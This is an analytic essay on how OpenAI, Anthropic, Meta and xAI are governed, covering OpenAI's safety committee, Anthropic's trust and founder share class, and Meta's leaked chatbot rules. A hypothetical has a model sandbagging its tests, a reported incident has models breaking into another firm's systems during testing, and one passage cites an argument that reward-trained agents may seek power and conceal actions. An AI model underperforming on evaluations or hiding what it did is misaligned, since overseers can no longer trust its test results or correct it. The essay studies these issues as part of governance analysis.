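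The rule also makes the wording of the mission more important. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, which the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim took as a sign that profits now came before safety. The remaining mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, surely implies some attention to safety. The company must keep publishing the OpenAI Charter, which lists long-term safety among its principles. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. But that promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so in Not For Private Gain's view it does not legally bind the company.

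The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The company must also sign a contract that gives the SSC the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI (2025) had already told governments that February that the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved. The attorneys general made this power harder to take away, because OpenAI must now notify Bonta before it materially changes the committee's authority. The contract and a September 2024 board resolution set out the committee's exact powers, but OpenAI has published neither.

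Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's, but may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same information as the company's directors. In 2024 OpenAI named three other members, Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman, who are all also directors of the company. The memorandum has no rule about who else may sit on the committee or who picks them.

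Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, which the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers provide together. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction of its own rights or a move out of California. Bonta can hire experts to review such a transaction at the Foundation's expense. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. The company must also publish a report at least annually on its progress towards the mission, which is more than Delaware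 law requires of a PBC.

Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum sets no fines. Bonta relied on OpenAI's information being accurate and reserved all legal rights, so an attorney general could reopen the matter after discovering that OpenAI had hidden something important. Bonta said in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized", but none of the notice periods applies to the release of a model.

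### Stronger than the plan, weaker than the old structure

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the terms protect the mission better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She seems clearly right, since the December 2024 plan gave the nonprofit no power over safety. Not For Private Gain also called the result a substantial improvement on that plan, but insisted that the restructuring did nothing for the mission.

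The 2025 conditions look weaker when compared with the 2019 structure, under which the mission came before profit in every decision and the nonprofit had reserved the right to govern AGI. Now the mission has priority only on safety and security, Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI, and the profit caps are gone. But an attorney general who has specific written promises and regular meetings may supervise OpenAI more actively than one who has only a general power over charities.

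In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), wrote that the company had made several changes because of its talks with the attorneys general, and that both OpenAI and the public were better off for them. He also argued that the Foundation's shares would let it benefit from the company's success and spend the proceeds on charity, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI. The grants will benefit the people they help, but that is a different kind of benefit from being able to stop a dangerous model.

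### A model that passes the tests but worries the committee

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model with strong skills in biology. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It then needs strong safeguards before release. If it reaches the Critical threshold, for instance because it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, it also needs strong safeguards during development. OpenAI's tests put this model just below High. But the SSC suspects that the model deliberately underperformed, which AI researchers call sandbagging.

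The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reviews the results and makes the first recommendation, which is to release the model without the extra safeguards because it is below the threshold. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject this advice. According to Stokel-Walker, the final decision belongs to Altman or someone he designates. In this example, Altman approves the release.

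The SSC could now ask for another round of tests, which might delay the model without any formal order. If the new results did not satisfy the committee, it could demand the High safeguards anyway or halt the release. The company's directors could not object because of lost revenue. If managers released the model regardless, the company would probably be breaking its contract with the Foundation. The Foundation could then replace the company's directors, and either attorney general could go to court.

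Open defiance like this is unlikely. More likely, the committee would never hear about the suspicion, because its members are part-time and depend on the company for information. They might also hesitate to annoy the colleagues they sit with on the other board. The terms do not prevent employees from threatening to leave, as they did in 2023, but delaying one model is a much smaller step than dismissing the chief executive and less likely to cause a revolt.

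If the SSC stopped a model, the public would probably not learn about it at the time. OpenAI does not have to announce the decision, and the annual report does not have to list the committee's decisions. The attorneys general might hear about it at their next quarterly meeting. People outside OpenAI know that the committee has formally delayed models only because Elon Musk sued the company and Kolter had to testify.

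Halting a release may also be too late to prevent harm. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during testing, before any release. The SSC also oversees development, but Not For Private Gain could not determine whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release.

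OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework itself, and OpenAI (2026) describes it as including practices beyond current legal requirements. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of any such model until it had specified suitable safeguards, which it had not yet done. OpenAI paused many of Astra's training and testing jobs, let others continue if they met a new security standard, and promised to update the framework. Not For Private Gain credited the company for slowing down but objected that it was improvising safeguards it should have written in advance.

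### The first year

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its requests for more information had delayed a model in practice. Nobody had pushed back, Kolter said. This is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what it is shown. But the testimony does not identify the models or the committee's concerns. Some of the delays may also have happened before the attorneys general set their conditions, since the SSC is older than the memorandum.

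The critics' main complaint has been the overlap between the boards. When the restructuring closed, Kolter was the only one of the Foundation's eight directors not on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors to both boards: David Vélez, who runs the bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. Both banks are OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten directors then had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after the deal, adds that D'Angelo held shares in the chip maker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. In its account of the restructuring, OpenAI described every Foundation director except Altman as independent.

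OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because the directors of 2023 were often poorly informed about the business, and directors who sit on the company's board should know more. But Kolter, as an observer, gets the same information without owing a duty to the company's stockholders. If information were the only problem, OpenAI could make every Foundation director an observer.

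On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC, with a non-voting observer's seat at the company. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, studying how to make AI systems do what people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but will stay out of its model evaluations and any of its work that concerns OpenAI.

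In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) was unusually pessimistic for a new director. Christiano argued that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people, and that each improvement would then produce better automated researchers, perhaps leading to superintelligence within months. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, stressing that these were subjective estimates, not the output of a model.

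Christiano did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it did what the situation required. Christiano was encouraged by how seriously the other directors took the issue, but wrote that joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify from outside. The secrecy around the SSC makes outside verification difficult.

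Christiano's appointment brought the number of directors who sit only on the Foundation's board to two out of 11. *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum and suggested it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. It also complained that OpenAI had acted at the last minute, which is a bit harsh since the deadline was six weeks away. A better objection might be that the memorandum referred to "at least one current" director, which sounds as if someone already on both boards was supposed to leave the company's board. But Delaware's version required two directors who do not serve on the company's board, and the appointment clearly satisfies that.

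Even if Christiano and Kolter always agree, they are a minority on the Foundation's board. On the SSC, they would be two of five members if the three others named in 2024 still serve.

Not For Private Gain checked the promises one by one in early September, just before Christiano joined.

| Promise | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | Compliant | It still holds the Class N shares |
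| Same mission for both bodies, Charter published | Compliant | No public changes |
| SSC can require safety measures or halt a release | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
| SSC has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | The contract is secret |
| Notice, meetings and training | Presumed compliant | Little or no public information |
| Measures to protect teenagers | Partially compliant | New protections, but lawsuits allege that they are inadequate |
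| Board committees of independent directors | Uncertain | No public confirmation that they exist |
| Only the mission counts on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | Safety incidents during the year |
| Majority of independent directors | Potentially noncompliant | Directors' commercial ties |
| Staff and resources for the Foundation | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff for oversight |
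| Second director who sits only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | Deadline in late October |
| Annual public report | To be determined | None published yet |

"Presumed compliant" mostly means that outsiders cannot tell whether the conditions are being met. A serious accident is also weaker grounds for doubting the mission-only rule than it looks, because it does not show that directors were thinking about money. They may have considered only the mission and still made a mistake, or the decisions may never have reached them.

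*OpenAI Report Card* was harsher, concluding that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also accused the company of dissolving four safety teams in about two years, including the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still exists.

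Both groups of critics think the SSC needs its own staff, which seems to me the most useful of their complaints to act on.

The Foundation hired its first full-time employees only in March 2026, and by September it had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing the company. Asked about safety research, Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation was never meant to do safety research, but a committee of part-time directors can hardly check the company's work without its own staff.

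*OpenAI Report Card* treats this staffing as something the memorandum already requires, but the clause is narrower. It requires the company to supply, free of charge, whatever staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, including access to the company's research and models. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The board could therefore give the SSC a full-time technical staff whenever it chose, and Altman's managers would have no right to refuse.

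## Anthropic's trust, founders' share and stock market listing

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who have no financial stake in the company, choose most of its directors. As part of its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public for the first time and gave its seven founders a special share with slightly more than half of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic's trustees have to act through the directors they pick, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit has a committee that can halt a model.

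### The trust as announced in 2023

Anthropic set up the trust after its Series C fundraising round. The company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust may hold and which carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic wanted them to have no financial interest in the company, so that they could weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders.

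Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Its trustees manage it to achieve a purpose, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people, such as somebody's children. This suits a mission as broad as Anthropic's, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, but the trust has no individual beneficiaries who would notice if the trustees neglected their work.

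The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. The trustees also gained the right to advance notice of some major decisions. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees.

A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter prefer this to the unchecked independence of OpenAI's old board.

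### Unpublished terms and an empty seat

Critics complained that the trust's terms were secret. Someone who doesn't know the size of that majority can't tell whether the trust seriously constrains the company or whether its main owners could remove it when it became inconvenient. The founders and a few large investors might be able to gather two thirds of the votes, but 90% would require almost everyone.

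The complaint came up again in October 2026, when loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, tried to reconstruct the arrangement from the company's certificate of incorporation. loops, who posts under that name on the discussion forum LessWrong, found nothing in the certificate that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The trust also seemed to be a party to a second unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement, which might oblige it to choose directors in a particular way. loops urged Anthropic to publish both, but accepted that it might soon do so as part of its listing.

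Under the certificate, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the transfer of most of the company's shares. The trust could then ask its directors to object.

Critics also said that the trust's power was untested. By October 2026 the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest. For about five months, the board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and the trust lacked the majority it was supposed to have. If the board tied, the certificate let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, cast the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

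The directors may never have divided along those lines, in which case the vacancy made no difference. But the trustees could have restored their majority at any time by appointing a director, so the delay does not suggest that they guard their power closely.

### Five classes of shares

In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* revealed that the company was asking its shareholders to approve a special class of stock for the founders. An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus for investors, gave the details on 26 October. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, and the company went public two days later.

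| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the other three directors | None |
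| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The single Class F share's votes rise and fall with the number of other votes. If there were 10 billion Class A shares, it would carry about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then issued another 10 billion, the Class F share's votes would double. New investors can therefore dilute one another's voting power but not the founders'. Anthropic warned in the filing that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

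The seven founders are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (Anthropic's president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together, these shares amount to roughly a tenth of the company.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, which would normally mean giving away 80% of their votes. Under the new Class F structure, a founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep the same say over the controlling vote. Anthropic justified the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

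Giving founders extra votes is common in the industry. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual in that its founders' votes do not count toward electing most of the board.

Large suppliers hold Class N shares, which have no vote. If a supplier sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to voting Class A shares. Another 846.8 million Class N shares, or roughly 5% of the company, went to the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic set up to donate to charity and possibly to help people who lose their jobs to AI. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83 a share.

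The filing's cover describes the employees' Class E stock only briefly, but the stock's votes evidently affect the trust's power. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Ordinary employees therefore hold a deciding vote between the founders and the trust, the two most powerful groups in the company.

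### Who sits on the board and the trust

Before the listing, holders of common stock had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to the board, and holders of preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust's three directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Since the listing, the founders' share has been decisive for the three seats that the trust does not fill.

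In the filing, Anthropic promised that the trust's directors would be a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes empty seats. These directors can therefore lose their majority in practice if the trustees are slow to fill a seat, as the vacancy after Kreps's resignation showed.

Nasdaq, where the shares trade, treats Anthropic as a controlled company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published the day after the filing, attributes this to the trust's power over the board. Controlled companies do not need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and governance committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Liddell and Narasimhan. Both came from the trust, so nobody from management sat on it.

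The trust itself had four members and a vacancy in October 2026:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to help run GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine is chief executive of a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke, an economist, chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and joined the trust in July 2026.
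- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on defence and technology, joined in October.

The fifth seat had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees hold no equity and are independent of management. Cuéllar's move doesn't break that rule, but a trustee who might later want a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Barring trustees from such jobs for a few years after they leave the trust would be a simple way to remove that incentive.

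### The trust wants to replace a director

Suppose the trustees decide that one of the four directors they elected has become too deferential to management, but Dario Amodei thinks the director is excellent and wants them to stay.

If three trustees want to replace the director, the trust can use its Class T share to remove the director and elect somebody else. One of the five trustee seats is empty, so the trustees could split two against two, in which case the director would probably stay. The founders' 50.1% is irrelevant because neither their Class F stock nor the public's shares can vote on the four board seats the trust fills. Daniela Amodei could argue for another candidate as a member of the nominating committee, but the trust would choose.

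The founders' best remaining option would be to overrule the trust, and on Mowshowitz's reading they would need the employees' support. They would have to explain to the staff why a supposedly independent body should not be allowed to do its main job. Management would win if the staff agreed and lose to the trust if they did not.

If the director instead holds one of the other three seats, the founders can re-elect the director even if every other shareholder objects, and the trust has no vote. The trust could only make sure that its own four directors were willing to outvote the other three.

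Those four directors could also remove Dario Amodei, as OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman, and the special share would not give the founders a direct vote on the decision. As at OpenAI, the outcome would then depend heavily on the staff. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's could help to overrule the trust with a vote. A vote would probably damage the company less than a threat of mass resignation, but it would also make a justified dismissal easier to reverse.

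### Founders and investors disagree about a delay

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would be very profitable. The founders want to test it for three more months before releasing it, but outside shareholders want it on sale immediately.

Shareholders do not vote on product launches. At a shareholder meeting, the investors could at most propose a resolution or try to elect more impatient directors. Even if every Class A share supported them, they would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%, and in practice the margin would be wider because the founders also hold Class A shares.

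They could also sue to enforce Anthropic's balancing duty as a public benefit corporation. Holding $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price, is now enough to bring such a suit. But a court would be very unlikely to rule against a three-month delay meant to protect people the model might harm. The investors' real remedy is to sell their shares. A falling share price would not change any votes, but it would hurt employees who own stock and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

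The founders would outvote outside shareholders by the same margin if the positions were reversed and the founders wanted to release a model that those shareholders considered dangerous. The trust's four directors could still stop the release, since they outnumber the other three, but only if the decision came before the board.

The board might not get to vote on whether a model is released. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on such questions. A chief executive who was confident that a model was safe could release it without asking the board. This is the most important gap in the structure, because the trust can influence a launch only if its directors have the chance to vote. The four directors could close the gap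 by passing a resolution that requires the board's approval to release any model above a certain level of risk.

The founders might also disagree. If three favoured the delay, three opposed it and the seventh abstained, neither side would have a majority. In that case, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. If 80% of the Class A votes backed a resolution calling for a quick release, so would 80% of the founders' votes, and the outside investors would win. A split like this would give public shareholders an influence that they otherwise lack.

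### What changes as founders leave

The founders' share ends once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Four founders could leave, and the other three would still control 50.1% of the general vote. If a majority of those three can decide how to vote, two people, possibly the Amodei siblings, could control that 50.1%.

When the Class F share disappears, the other shareholders will be able to elect the three directors whom the founders used to choose, but not all at once. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so an investor who wanted to replace all three directors might have to win votes at three annual meetings. Companies once used such staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since switched to electing every director annually.

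The trust's share does not expire. Once the founders' share is gone, the trustees will be by far the most powerful group in the company, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. In the example of the dangerous model, the four directors elected by the trust would face three chosen by public investors, and management would have no founders' majority behind it. The quality of the trustees matters only moderately while the founders are active, but it would then become crucial.

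Anthropic also planned for the Class T share ending up with someone not bound by the company's mission. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Those provisions are very hard to enforce in court, so they would be a weak substitute for a trust that wanted to protect the mission.

### Insulation from the market

The main argument for the design is that it lets Anthropic's leaders make expensive decisions for safety without worrying that shareholders will replace them. In an ordinary listed company, a hedge fund can buy a stake, complain about a delayed product and campaign for new directors, but such a campaign would have almost no chance at Anthropic.

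The structure also makes the company very difficult to buy. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed to Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had considered him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse. A merger would need the approval of both Anthropic's board, where the trust's directors have the majority, and its stockholders, among whom the founders have the majority, so either the trust's directors or the founders could block it.

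People credit Anthropic with several independent vetoes, which is accurate for a sale of the company but much less so for the release of a model. Management can release a model without the approval of the shareholders, and possibly without that of the board, so the release goes ahead unless somebody stops it.

The design does address one weakness exposed by OpenAI's crisis, in which the old directors had no powerful group behind them when the staff and investors turned against them. If Anthropic's founders and trustees both want to delay a model, investors have no formal means of stopping them. The protection is much weaker when the founders want to go faster.

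### Pressure that needs no votes

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares Google's ordinary corporate form with OpenAI's successive structures and Anthropic's trust in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a study for the AI Now Institute. She is sceptical that any of these structures makes much difference. She argues that the companies all end up favouring profit when it conflicts with their mission, because AI is so expensive that they constantly need to raise money.

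Anthropic's finances give this argument some force. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. By Mowshowitz's count, it already had $131 billion on hand, but it had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Together, this cash would cover less than a third of that commitment. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors, and a long delay to an important model would make all of them more nervous.

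On the other hand, a company with about $250 billion in cash could afford to delay one model by three months. The financial pressure would be much harder to resist if the safety concern required Anthropic to stop for a year or more while its competitors carried on.

Some of the pressure could come from suppliers. Google bought about $10 billion of stock in the offering, and in exchange the financing Anthropic could still request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Broadcom, which sells Anthropic computing equipment and has offered to lend it money for some of the payments, bought about $1 billion. A supplier with non-voting stock can't use it to elect directors, but can still slow deliveries or refuse a loan.

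Roberto Tallarita made a similar argument about OpenAI in 2023, warning that people who control what a company needs can get around its rules. He returned to the subject just before Anthropic's listing in Frazier (2026), *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast about what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. By his earlier reasoning, the share classes address the weaker source of pressure. Anthropic's outside shareholders would have struggled to stop a delay even without them, because the law defers to directors, but the company still depends on its suppliers and staff as much as OpenAI did.

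According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI systems help build better ones, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown, because Anthropic thinks the whole industry has to slow down together. The founders could sincerely believe that a pause would only help less careful developers, and no voting arrangement protects a company from its leaders' belief that they must stay ahead.

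### Reliance on a few people

The obvious objection is that the founders hold too much control. Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that no one can outvote Dario Amodei and the six other founders on general matters. Popular AI (2026) added in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that people who use Claude can't gain any influence by buying shares. The founders' judgement will therefore shape the rules of a product that many people depend on, even if that judgement gets worse.

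The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their stock reduces their personal interest in a high share price but still leaves them a large one. At the offer price, the 20% that each founder could keep would be worth about $4 billion.

The trust is supposed to check the founders, but its membership is a problem. Anthropic put AI safety first in its 2023 list of the trustees' fields of expertise, yet none of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in it. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems about right. People who have run a central bank or a large health charity may be very good at choosing directors and noticing when an executive is evasive, but they are less likely to realise by themselves that a safety test was badly designed.

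This would matter less if the directors they elected had the missing knowledge, but the safety and risk committee consisted of a drug company's chief executive and a former government official. The drug industry has long experience of testing dangerous products before selling them, and the committee can presumably ask Anthropic's researchers for help. But those researchers work for the managers the committee is meant to supervise. Appointing a safety researcher to the trust's vacant seat would be an easy improvement, though appointing one to the board would help more.

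When Cuéllar joined the trust, Anthropic said the trust's role was to select directors and advise the company on how to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. The company can easily ignore advice, so nearly all of the trust's power lies in choosing directors. Frazier called the arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also "a gamble of sorts" on the character of the five trustees. He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

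It will also be difficult for outsiders to tell whether the gamble is succeeding. Experts told ABC News that the filing gives Anthropic wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Earlier listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller and offer little guidance. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Anthropic's record in 2026 is mixed, since it refused a contract term that the US government wanted but also loosened its own safety policy.

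## Meta and xAI: companies controlled by one person

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI each have enough votes to choose, without anyone else's support, the directors who are supposed to supervise them. At Anthropic, the seven founders need one another's votes, and a trust picks most of the board.

### How the two men hold control

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and develops its own AI models. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten, and Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the Class B stock. This gives him 61% of the votes, though he owns roughly 13% of the company, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an investor network.

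Meta's attendance figures for its annual meeting in May show how safe that majority is (Meta, 2026). The 1.76 billion Class A shares at the meeting had one vote each, while the 342 million Class B shares had ten each, or 3.42 billion in total. If every Class A share had supported a proposal and every Class B share opposed it, the proposal would have lost by 66% to 34%.

Shareholders made ten proposals at that meeting, including that every share carry an equal vote and that Meta consider child safety when it sets executives' pay. The board opposed all ten, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* (2026), and Barchart (2026) reported that they were defeated.

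Musk founded xAI in 2023. It took over his social network X in March 2025. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI, paying in SpaceX shares. The deal valued xAI at about $250 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). xAI has since changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence.

SpaceX raised $75 billion in its initial public offering in June 2026, the most any company has raised in one. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) stated that Musk would hold about 82% of the votes after the offering. His Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, and his majority of the total vote lets him choose the other directors too. Fortune (2026) put his share of the equity at 42% shortly before the listing.

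SpaceX also protects its chief executive from removal more than Meta does. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, so the directors can't dismiss him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this "not common", because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive (Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*). In an ordinary controlled company, the directors can at least dismiss the founder and make him replace them in public. SpaceX also does not plan to have a majority of independent directors, according to The Texas Lawbook.

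### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters revealed the contents of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document was more than 200 pages long and set out which answers the people building and training Meta's chatbots should treat as acceptable.

Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one sample answer, the chatbot admired an eight-year-old's body. But the rules forbade describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay (*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*). They also let the chatbots produce false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people (Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*).

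Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. It called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" but did not comment on the passage about race, PC Gamer reported. If the examples did contradict Meta's policies, its reviewers had approved content that violated those policies.

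Within weeks, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers. That September, TechBriefly (2025) described revised guidelines that ban romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one. The guidelines also bar the chatbots from giving minors advice about intimacy.

Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the Reuters report. Later that month, 44 state attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, ordered seven companies, including Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on young users. In issuing the orders, the FTC did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The Los Angeles verdict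 against Meta in March 2026 was about addictive design, not the chatbot rules.

### How a complete approval process can pass a harmful rule

Outsiders don't know what Meta's reviewers discussed. My best guess is that each department answered a narrow question, and none had to decide whether the company should make a product that flirts with children. A lawyer might ask whether a rule exposes the company to liability, a policy specialist whether it fits the other rules, and an engineer whether trainers can apply it consistently. A rule that permits romance but forbids descriptions of sex could pass all three checks because it draws a clear line.

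The document's definition of "acceptable" probably made approval easier. Acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", according to the passage quoted in eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, so reviewers could approve an answer without recommending it.

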